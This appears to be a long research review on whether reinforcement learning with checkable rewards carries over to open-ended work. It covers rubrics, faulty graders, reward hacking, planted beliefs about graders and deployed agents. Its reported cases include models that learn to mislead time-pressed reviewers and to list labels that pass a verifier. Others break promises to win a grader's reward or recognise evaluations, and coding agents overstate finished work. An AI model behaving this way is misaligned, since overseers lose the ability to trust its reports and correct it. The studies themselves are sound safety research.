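The size of these effects depends on the judge. When Yin and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash judge three of the models again, the chat-trained model's AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 61.2 to 21.9 and the mathematics-trained model's from 29.9 to 8.9. The order stayed the same, but the difference between these two shrank from 31 points to 13. On Arena-Hard, chat training still led by about 14 points after a statistical adjustment for answer length and formatting, so those do not explain its advantage.

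The reward model was trained on preferences, and the benchmarks measure another model's preferences, so a policy that had learned to win approval rather than to be correct could score well on both. The chat-trained model's results on mathematics and programming show that it did not become less accurate in those areas as it gained approval. They do not show what it would do on questions where the reward model scores a wrong answer above a right one.

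Most of the requests were also ones that people can judge fairly well. For example, a teacher wanted help with a science project, and a traveller wanted affordable accommodation in Hong Kong. Many such tasks are fuzzy, but people do not systematically misjudge them. Yin and colleagues also tested only single replies from models of 3 to 8 billion parameters that did not use a separate reasoning stage. Current reasoning models are much larger and learn from far more varied problems, so their training could carry over better or worse.

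### Other subjects with stored answers

An earlier, more optimistic result covers a wider range of subjects. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 open models that had become good at mathematics. For most models, the gains did not carry over to other kinds of task. They carried over more consistently in models trained by reinforcement learning than in those trained by supervised fine-tuning (imitating worked solutions).

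To isolate the training method, Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on one set of mathematics problems in different ways. One version learned by reinforcement from correct answers, and another imitated solutions by a larger model. They then tested both on four benchmarks that require little reasoning:

| Benchmark | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation of long solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
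| CoQA, questions in conversation | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| MC-TACO, common sense about time | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval, recognizing invented claims | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |
| Average | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

Both versions improved greatly at mathematics, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the damage from imitation. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal activations and word probabilities less than imitation did, which may be why it preserved other abilities. Yin and colleagues found a similar but smaller difference between the two methods. When their 4-billion-parameter model imitated 5,000 mathematics solutions, its AlpacaEval 2 score rose only from 4.3 to 5.2.

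Huan and colleagues summarize transfer with a transferability index:

$$\text{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average relative gain on the other benchmarks}}{\text{average relative gain on mathematics}}$$

A relative gain is the improvement divided by the original score, so a rise from 10 to 20 counts as 100% and a rise from 70 to 80 as about 14%. The version trained by reinforcement learning had an index of 29.3 for the four benchmarks above. Nearly all of that comes from CoQA, which asks questions about a passage of text. The base model scored only 10% on it, and the relative gain was 182%. Without CoQA, the index would be about 4.6. The base model's low score may reflect how it formatted its answers more than what it understood. If so, the index without CoQA is the better guide.

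These benchmarks also test only work that can be checked. Huan and colleagues scored all of them by accuracy, and IFEval consists of instructions that a program can verify, such as writing a required number of words. Their experiment shows that training on mathematics can help in other subjects that have an answer key. It provides only indirect evidence about whether such training helps with writing a report or giving advice.

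### Guesses at an exchange rate

Some people have tried to estimate how much training on checkable tasks improves performance on uncheckable ones. The forum essay *AI in 2025* lists whether training on tasks with verifiers helps with tasks without them as an open question for the following year. In the comments, its author guessed that the spillover was less than 10% of what it would be if both kinds of task improved proportionally.

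A commenter, apparently the AI safety researcher Jacob Pfau, asked how many more training examples a developer would need from a checkable task to do as well on a nearby uncheckable task as by training on it directly. The comment is anonymous in the copied thread, but it links to Pfau's page as the writer's own. He guessed that it would most likely take between 3 and 10 times as many. In his example, the developer trains a model on more olympiad problems instead of training it to compare the clarity of two proofs. He gave no measurements to support the range and added that the multiplier would not really be constant, because returns diminish.

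In data from Yin and colleagues, training on 1,000 chat prompts with a reward model produced an AlpacaEval 2 score of 34.8, and training on 5,000 checkable questions from many subjects produced 35.1. By this rough comparison, one chat prompt had about the same effect as five checkable questions at that level of performance, a ratio within Pfau's range.

The rate does not hold at higher scores. With 3,000 chat prompts the score was 46.4, and no run that used only answer checks reached that, including General-Reasoner-4B with its 230,000 questions. If performance levels off below the target, adding more checkable problems will not reach it. The comparison is imperfect because the runs with more prompts also had more training steps, and conversation is further from mathematics than judging the clarity of a proof. Still, a developer who planned for ten times as many mathematics problems would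 probably have fallen short of 46.4.

### Supplying a grader with a rubric

Developers do not have to count on transfer if they can construct a usable grader for the open-ended task. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, did this with checklists for individual questions. For each medical or scientific prompt, a strong language model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. Another model then judged whether each response met them. In the simplest version, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response satisfies:

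$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}, \qquad c_j(x,y) \in \{0,1\}$$

Here *c<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if response *y* to prompt *x* meets criterion *j*, and *w<sub>j</sub>* is the weight of that criterion. If the only criterion is that the final answer matches the stored one, the formula reduces to the reward in RLVR. When a language model has to judge a criterion such as "explains the risk clearly", the reward resembles RLVR's only in form, because the model's judgement can be wrong.

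Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain has one criterion of each kind, and the essential one is to advise emergency care. A response that omits this advice but meets the other three criteria scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. A response that gives the advice and avoids the pitfall, but meets neither of the other two criteria, gets the same score. Gunjal and colleagues had better results when they instead showed the judge model the whole rubric and asked for one overall rating.

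Their test on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, compared several training signals:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge model's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge model's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
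| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics clearly helped, but much of the benefit depended on someone knowing a good answer. Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers worked barely better than having a judge rate responses against reference answers with no rubric. When nobody can write a reliable reference answer, developers would have only the weaker kind of rubric, and they might not know which important criteria it omitted.

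In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded the results, so part of the HealthBench gain could reflect that model's preferences. A second result avoids this problem because it comes from GPQA-Diamond, whose multiple-choice questions have stored answers. On that benchmark, a policy trained with rubrics on scientific questions scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on a judge's overall ratings.

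### When the criteria change during training

A fixed rubric can become less useful as the model learns to satisfy it. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write short fiction with a fixed rubric. Its reward rose almost to the maximum, but its win rate against the original model did not consistently improve. They then had a frozen copy of the original model compare pairs of stories, one criterion at a time. Every 100 steps they added a criterion, which received half of the total weight, and the older criteria shared the other half equally.

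This version was still improving after 1,000 steps. On a fiction benchmark judged by GPT-5.2, it beat the original model in 73.9% of comparisons, while a version trained with a fixed rubric did so in 57.5%. Human readers preferred its stories to those of the original model 70.5% of the time. The judge used in training was no stronger than the model being trained, so the gain depended on that judge being better at recognizing a good story than at writing one. Motwani and colleagues had tested this separately by having models write several stories and choose the best. GPT-5.2 usually preferred the chosen stories to single attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of stories to choose from.

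The human preferences are important evidence because they came from outside the training loop. They show that a model can improve at open-ended writing without an answer key or a stronger judge. They also show that people can grade fiction, at least by saying which of two stories they prefer.

*From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) gives open-ended work an artificial check by turning the goal of writing well into a game of telling identities apart, in which each guess is right or wrong. It reports gains in summarization and creative writing as well as in mathematics. However, the exact check applies to the game, and the developer still has to find out whether playing it well requires better writing. The game is therefore another training proxy, though one much closer to writing than mathematics is.

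Developers can also combine the two kinds of reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes work in which combining answer checks on closed problems with rubrics on open questions outperformed using either alone. Yin and colleagues found more of a trade-off. On an even mix of mathematics and chat prompts, switching the mathematics prompts from the reward model to an exact check raised the MATH500 score from 78.6 to 81.0 but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 54.0 to 46.5, while the Arena-Hard score hardly changed.

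### Training the critic on checkable problems

When the Chinese developer Moonshot AI trained its open model Kimi K2 in 2025, it used checkable problems to improve the model's grading as well as its responses. Moonshot describes writing a research report as a typical task without a verifiable reward. For such tasks, the model acted as its own critic, judging its responses against rubrics, and these judgements supplied the reward. During the same training, the model attempted problems with exact checks, and the developers used the results to keep updating the critic.

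A critic that learns to recognize correct solutions may also become better at judging subjective work. This applies the inference from checkable to uncheckable tasks to the grader. The approach has an advantage over training the policy on mathematics alone, because the policy still practises on open-ended tasks, but the critic's errors become part of the reward.

How well this works depends on what the critic learns from the checkable problems. *Variation in Verification* found that language models often grade mathematics by solving the problem themselves. That skill could help a critic catch a wrong calculation in a research report, or a claim that contradicts the data. It would help less in judging whether the findings support the report's main conclusion, because the critic's own answer may be no more reliable than the author's.

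Kimi K2's overall performance cannot show whether training on checkable problems improves a critic's judgement of open-ended work, because the model also learned from many other kinds of data. A direct test would be to train two critics that differ only in whether their training included checkable problems, then compare their verdicts on research reports with those of specialists. The most useful reports would be those that mislead most readers but not the specialists.

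## Experiments with graders that can be wrong

A critic that misjudges research reports passes its mistakes on to the policy it trains. Researchers can study how this happens by training a model on tasks with known answers, using a grader that is sometimes wrong. These experiments provide questions on which the correct answer differs from the one the grader approves, which the calculation with three hypotheses needed.

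### Reviewers with too little time

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models. One answered questions about long passages from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension set, by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs for APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. People judged the models' answers to 250 questions from each set without knowing whether an answer came from before or after the training. They had three minutes per reading question and ten per program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

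For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one fitted to people's verdicts on this kind of answer and the other to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. They had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model, so they imitated how reviewers tested programs. Because reviewers in a pilot study wrote two or three simple tests per program, the training rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward agreed with reviewers' verdicts (correlation of 0.59) almost as well as reviewers agreed with one another (0.63).

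| Training | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three runs. In the first, reviewers ended up wrong on 58.5% of questions with two possible answers, which is worse than random guessing. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because reviewers used their full three minutes on the reading questions before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the later programs than on the earlier ones.

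Before training, the reading model often undermined its own wrong answers by contradicting itself or citing irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, it argued more consistently and invented more plausible evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so reviewers relied more on their own tests, and its wrong programs often passed all of them. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations. It was nearly perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but little better than chance in their own experiment.

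When Wen and colleagues used the correct answers as the reward instead, accuracy rose and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the trouble came from the grader's errors rather than from reinforcement learning itself. People who see mathematics as a special case can cite this comparison, since the same kind of training worked better with an exact grader.

ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* raises problems with the set-up of each run and describes a failed attempt to reproduce the result in the one setting tested. Reviewers also had only three minutes for a QuALITY passage, which has about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read, so they had to rely on the model's argument. The correct answers came from people without a time limit.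 The experiment therefore tests tasks that are hard to check in the time available, and is weaker evidence about tasks that careful people would still get wrong.

### Programs that accept wrong answers

A program can be a poor grader too. *Arctic-SWE*, from the data company Snowflake, audited three public collections of software-engineering tasks and found that the tests for nearly a third of the tasks accept a wrong repair. Removing those tasks or strengthening their tests improved accuracy on held-out problems in runs that differed only in their data.

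Training with faulty tests still helped. With an unfiltered public collection, Snowflake's method raised a 4-billion-parameter model from 47.4% to 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. With curated data, the model reached 65.0%. Wrong repairs that pass the tests do less harm if the model rarely finds them, and a model that has just begun to fix bugs may find an honest repair more easily than a deceptive one. That could change as the model improves. The benchmark also grades with tests, so it may miss some of the same faults.

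In other tasks, a model can find a flaw in the check more easily than it can find the solution. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes problems in which a model must infer a logical rule from examples. The check tested only whether the output sorted the given examples correctly. Suppose the examples are twenty shapes in two groups. A model can state the property that separates the groups or list the group for each shape, and both outputs pass. Models trained with RLVR systematically stopped inferring rules and listed the labels instead. Such a list can't classify a twenty-first shape, so training counted these outputs as successes even though they didn't demonstrate rule inference, the one ability that could transfer to new cases.

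Rubrics have the same weakness. Scale Labs reported in September 2026 that a judge model can keep giving higher scores during rubric-based training while the answers get worse. Its remedy borrows from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one part. As in the experiment with short fiction, noticing the problem required a measure of quality that wasn't used in training.

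### From exploiting tests to other misconduct

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) suggests that these failures can affect behaviour beyond the tasks where the grader is weak. The researchers gave models information about possible exploits, either in a prompt or through fine-tuning on synthetic documents, and then trained them with reinforcement learning on coding tasks of the kind Anthropic uses for its products. Models that learned to exploit the tests also behaved badly in evaluations unrelated to those tasks. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour much more widely.

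In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reproduced part of the result with open models. Its most extreme examples of misconduct came from models that had read about the exploits in their prompts. Some models that had learned about the exploits from documents misbehaved more often overall, and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model was among the worst. In one comparison, UK AISI also saw more misalignment when the model reasoned about the exploit before using it.

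Because the researchers supplied the information about exploits, these experiments show what can happen once a model learns to cheat, but not how often ordinary training would lead a model to start. They are still a warning for the argument about supervision that misconduct may transfer too. In these experiments, reinforcement on coding tasks with a check led to misconduct in quite different situations.

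One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt says that the exploit is allowed. A model that uses the exploit is then following instructions, so training is less likely to teach it to ignore what its developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describe the remedy as partial because models trained this way can still generalize badly. Inoculation prompting also leaves the faulty score in place, so although the model may cheat with fewer side effects, it still gets no training signal for doing the real task where the exploit is easier.

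### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In all these experiments the grader made mistakes during training, so training rewarded approval over correctness. Højmark and colleagues, from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, devised a way to look for the same preference in models whose training scores cannot reveal it. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, so a model whose behaviour merely happens to earn reward does not count.

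Their method changes the model's beliefs about the grader and measures whether its behaviour follows:

1. Researchers describe a fictional world in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite.
2. A language model expands each authority's part of the description into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers.
3. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents in which the two authorities have swapped preferences.
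4. They give both copies the same tasks and compare the results.

Most of the preferences were about Python style, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. Neither choice is better, so nobody needs an answer key. The other authority was the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, an invented European law, which should matter little to a coding model.

The method includes a second authority because an earlier version without one failed. A model that learns that the grader prefers double quotes may conclude that users prefer them too, and use them to please users. Setting the two authorities against each other rules out that explanation. Højmark and colleagues used fine-tuning rather than stating the preference in the prompt because capable models may recognize such a prompt as a test. GPT-5.5 did so in one example and wrote code to match its guess about the evaluator's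 preference.

The measure is a difference in log-odds. Take double quotes as the example. Let *p* be the share of answers that use them in the copy that believes the grader wants them, and *q* the share in the copy that believes the other authority does. Then

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$ A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, which they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, it picked out the right authority for each.

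They then applied it to intermediate versions of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The training run that produced these versions aimed to improve ability and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models' average tendency to side with the grader rose from early to late in the run. Comparisons that did not involve the grader changed little.

In a more serious test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents presented the grader as rewarding task completion and OpenAI's leadership as preferring honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. The table shows the share of about 300 attempts in which the model broke its promise.

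| Version of o3 | Grader believed to reward completion | Grader believed to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewards completion multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and by about 68 late in training. With that belief, the late model broke its promise 87% of the time, which was close to its rate before it read any documents. It became honest when it believed that honesty earned the reward. It often made the choice explicit in its written reasoning.

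This is the most direct evidence so far against the premise that training on checks teaches a model to do the task for its own sake. However, the models had no safety training, all the tasks involved code or agents working with it, and preferring the grader's quotation marks is very different from giving a false answer to a scientific question. Højmark and colleagues could not exclude that some difference between the documents favoured one authority. The late model might also simply have made more use of what it read. The flat comparisons between other authorities are only weak evidence against this, because a model that cared equally about users and leadership would show no gap between them however closely it followed the documents.

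Training that directly rewards cheating strengthens the tendency. Unmodified gpt-oss-120b shifted by 33 percentage points toward the grader's preference, even though nobody had trained it to cheat for the experiment. A version trained to exploit tests shifted by 86 points.

A developer can't rely on the model's written reasoning to reveal this. In evaluations testing for reward-seeking, the o3 versions mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of internal activations found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned one.

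### The attempt to repeat the result on Olmo 3

Olmo 3 is a good subject for a replication because its developers published versions from before and after RLVR. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji, then a student in the AI safety research course ARENA, applied the method to these versions. The effect did not appear, and vigji concluded that RLVR had not made Olmo a reward-seeker.

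If that holds up, RLVR does not turn every model into a reward-seeker, and something else about a model or its training must matter. Size and ability are obvious candidates. Wolfe reports in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* that the Olmo 3 models have 7 or 32 billion parameters and perform worse than the leading ones. A model needs some idea of how its grader works before it can pursue the grader's preferences, and a weaker model may never form one. The o3 run may also have been longer or offered more chances to gain reward by exploiting checks.

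The Olmo result does not show that the o3 measurement was wrong, because the two experiments tested different models. The null result could also reflect a failure of the method. If the synthetic documents did not change what Olmo believed while it was writing code, its behaviour would stay the same whether or not it was a reward-seeker. Højmark and colleagues saw this problem in early experiments, where models repeated a planted belief when asked about it but often failed to use it in their work. Training an Olmo model to please its grader, then checking whether the method detects the change, would help separate the two explanations.

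Other experiments with Olmo make it unlikely that the family is immune. The model in UK AISI's experiment became badly misaligned after learning to exploit tests. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* describes two 32-billion-parameter versions whose only difference is about three extra weeks of RLVR. Outputs from the version with more training mentioned roughly twice as often that it might be in an evaluation. A reward-seeking model would need to recognize when it is being tested, but recognizing a test doesn't show that a model is seeking reward.

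One series of models gave a positive result and another a negative one, so nobody can yet say which part of training is responsible. Apollo Research has since worked with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research on a way to measure which pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait more common, described in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Applying this method to a model at several points in training might show whether faulty checks cause reward-seeking to grow or whether it grows even when the checks are sound.

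People also disagree about what reward-seeking is. In *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, Apollo researchers suggest that current models probably seek the grader's approval as an end in itself. In a discussion of *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, one commenter doubts that o3 would seize control of its own reward if it could. The commenter thinks o3's goal in certain coding contexts is to "solve the task", but still expects similar training to make more capable models unsafe. Either motive is a problem for supervision on tasks that people can't grade, because a model that seeks approval and a model that finishes tasks by any means may both produce work that looks complete but isn't.

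### Guessing what a test measures

OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found a related pattern without planting any beliefs. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), they tested whether six models respected warnings and compared the results with similar situations in anonymized records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. People usually fear the opposite, that models behave well only when they think someone is watching.

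In the test, models often speculated about what the evaluators wanted. Attempts succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material.

The difference is large, but it may not come from a desire to score well. A model that sincerely took the warning for a planted instruction would have good reason to ignore it. Hsu and Arnesen also could match test cases with real ones only approximately. Still, the result shows that a developer can be misled, because the same model can look better or worse than it is depending on what it takes the test to be.

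Rates of cheating also vary greatly among current models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results from the testing company Gray Swan, which measured reward hacking in 25 scenarios. Two models had low rates, GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI (0.8%) and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic (4.1%). The rates were far higher for Grok 4.7 from SpaceXAI (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google DeepMind (62.8%).

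All these developers train reasoning models, so such training evidently doesn't have to lead to frequent cheating. A low rate of cheating is good for users, but it doesn't show why the model rarely cheats.

### Training for honesty and other good traits

If bad conduct can spread from one kind of task to others, good conduct might too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They wrote realistic conversations to test whether a model keeps traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and concern for human welfare under pressure. In one kind of scenario, the model has to admit uncertainty when it would be easy to overstate a scientific conclusion. They mixed a small number of these conversations into otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning and compared the resulting model with one trained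 from the same starting point with the same amount of computation.

The model with the additional material did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, including ones covering deception, reward hacking, harmful advice and medical conversations. If training had made no difference and the evaluations were independent, the chance of 44 or more improvements would be less than one in a million. The evaluations aren't independent, because many measure related traits and all compare the same trained models, but a result this consistent is still hard to dismiss as luck.

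Two further experiments tested whether the improvement extended to other subjects. After training on good conduct in health conversations only, the model improved on evaluations of reward hacking, deception and general misalignment outside health. When Jagadeesh and colleagues instead removed all health and science conversations from the trait material, the model still improved on health evaluations that used physicians' rubrics. A developer could use this transfer between subjects, because people can judge honesty fairly well in an ordinary medical conversation, and training there seems to encourage honesty in subjects where nobody has collected examples.

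The trained model was also harder to corrupt. Prompts that asked it to play a harmful character lowered its performance less than the comparison model's, while prompts that asked for helpful behaviour worked equally well on both. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice did much less damage to its behaviour outside medicine. But the comparison model in the fine-tuning test had received no reinforcement learning, so Jagadeesh and colleagues could not tell how much of the resistance came from the trait material.

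A sceptic could object that all 53 evaluations have graders, and that a model that had become better at guessing what graders approve of would improve on most of them. Researchers could test this with the method used on o3, by fine-tuning the trait-trained model on documents in which the grader rewards flattery but users want honesty, then checking whether it stays honest. If it did, the case for relying on such training where people can't judge the answers would be much stronger. But anyone who accepts emergent misalignment as evidence that bad behaviour generalizes should already accept the existing results as evidence that good behaviour does, since both come from the same general kind of evaluation.

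Work at Anthropic supports the same conclusion. Anthropic trained models in three ways: on documents about its written principles for Claude, on high-quality answers to difficult questions, and by reinforcement learning in varied environments. Each method reduced misconduct in scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave and were unlike the training material. The models' original training took place before Anthropic published its work on these scenarios, so that training could not have included descriptions of them.

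What a model learns from good examples also depends on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two models on documents about different sets of principles, then fine-tuned both on the same examples of good behaviour. The models could end up with different values, and the earlier documents helped determine which. The same supervision was therefore compatible with more than one set of values, much as the simple scenes in the diamond vault were compatible with either kind of reporter.

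Such documents may not have a lasting effect, though. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents about misaligned AI. It behaved worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason and did not carry over to more realistic conversations and agent tasks. On those realistic tests, models trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored about the same as models trained on documents about misaligned AI.

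## What deployed systems do on work that is hard to check

Experiments let researchers control what a model learns, but usually on artificial tasks. Deployed systems do real tasks, and nobody outside the developer knows exactly what they were trained on. If training on checkable problems had taught models to do good work in general, users should see about the same quality whether or not a task can be checked. If quality falls as checking gets harder, training may have taught models to satisfy graders, or its benefits may not extend to those tasks. Quality could also fall because tasks that are hard to check tend to be longer, vaguer and less like the training problems. Comparing quality also depends on people's judgments, which are least reliable when work is hardest to check.

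### One user's experience of overselling

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described his own use of AI agents. He had worked mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often leaving them to run unsupervised for long periods. He reports that they exaggerated what they had done, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. He saw this mostly on tasks that were large or difficult, outside ordinary software engineering, or hard to check with a program.

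In one case he asked Opus 4.5 to rewrite a program so that users could interrupt it at various points. The model added new versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they covered had changed. In its summary, the model presented keeping the old code as a deliberate choice to preserve compatibility. When he asked directly whether it had converted the program, it said it had not.

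The model also acknowledged the fault in other cases. In one, models built a set of questions that should have required several steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away an intermediate answer. When asked to show some examples, the model displayed them without comment, but it identified the flaw immediately when asked whether there were any problems. The model could evidently recognize the flaw, so asking a simple question may reveal much of what it leaves out.

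A second model used as a reviewer also helped, but Greenblatt found that it sometimes judged a failed task successful because of the first model's write-up. This occasionally happened even when he had instructed the reviewer to check for the exact kind of cheating involved. Runs that cheated could therefore get better reviews while achieving less. He estimates that tailoring prompts and reviews to the faults he had already noticed resolved about 80% of one problem and 50% of a related one. Someone who did not understand the work would have found this tailoring harder.

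Greenblatt judged the work himself and does not report a systematic count. He warns that his use is unusual because he often gives models tasks near the limit of their ability. A model will look unreliable to such a user however capable it becomes. His account is also biased in the other direction, because he could report only the overselling he eventually noticed, and overselling is easiest to miss on the tasks that are hardest to check.

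Greenblatt's main explanation is that developers trained these models on hard-to-check tasks with graders that rewarded the appearance of success. This fits the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training against hurried reviewers made wrong answers more convincing. If he is right, the overselling is weak evidence against easy-to-hard generalization, and may even be a reason to leave such tasks out of training until someone can grade them well. But Greenblatt also found that models seemed to barely try on conceptual and writing tasks where no program can help with grading. He thinks this has a partly separate cause. If that cause is too little training on such tasks, leaving more of them out would make the problem worse.

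### Research graded by the people who posed the question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used outside experts and a fixed procedure. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models can adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from what a model for tabular data expects. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for model calls, further credit for computing, and internet access. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a conference.

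| Criterion | Personas | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

Both overall scores are rejections, but the agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. People fixed one bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

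The agents' first ideas resembled those in the original papers, but the agents dropped them after small, weak tests. The personas agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration and settled on a method after five hours. The tabular agent tried a few signals from inside the model and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal would work. Both agents left more than half of their model credit unspent.

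This is roughly the pattern we would expect if training on checkable tasks mainly improves performance on similar tasks. Agents get an error message when a program crashes, but not when they draw a conclusion too early. But the engineering also consisted of many short tasks, while the research required good decisions over several days on questions that had taken the original authors months. Giving human researchers the same questions and six days would show how much of the shortfall is specific to the agents.

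Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent a reviewing model that saw only the finished paper. In fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such a reviewer might provide a useful training reward, but note that both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

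Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, in the sense of hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents started with attractive claims but abandoned them when the results contradicted them. Greenblatt's experience with earlier models was different. A few collaborators, however, thought that settling quickly for a negative result was itself a kind of reward hacking. The agents had also been told that they would be evaluated, and by what criteria. Their research was bad but not deceptive, so poor results on hard-to-check work are not by themselves evidence that a model has learned to please its grader.

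The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Two questions is also a very small sample, although a run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of them failed in similar ways. Blind review would remove the reviewers' bias, but a developer could still submit many papers and announce only those that get in. Conference reviewing is also noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

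Reports of successful AI research are often hard to check from outside. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had public code. Only 38% included the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run, and only 38% reported any method for checking that a result was new. The clearest successes it describes came from systems that used an external check, such as a proof checker or a program that measures performance, to select which results to keep.

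### Proofs with and without a machine check

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely written. They are a useful comparison because the same model produced work with and without an exact check. About 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the other results might contain errors.

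Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 more. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) notes that all three withdrawn manuscripts were among those without Lean proofs.

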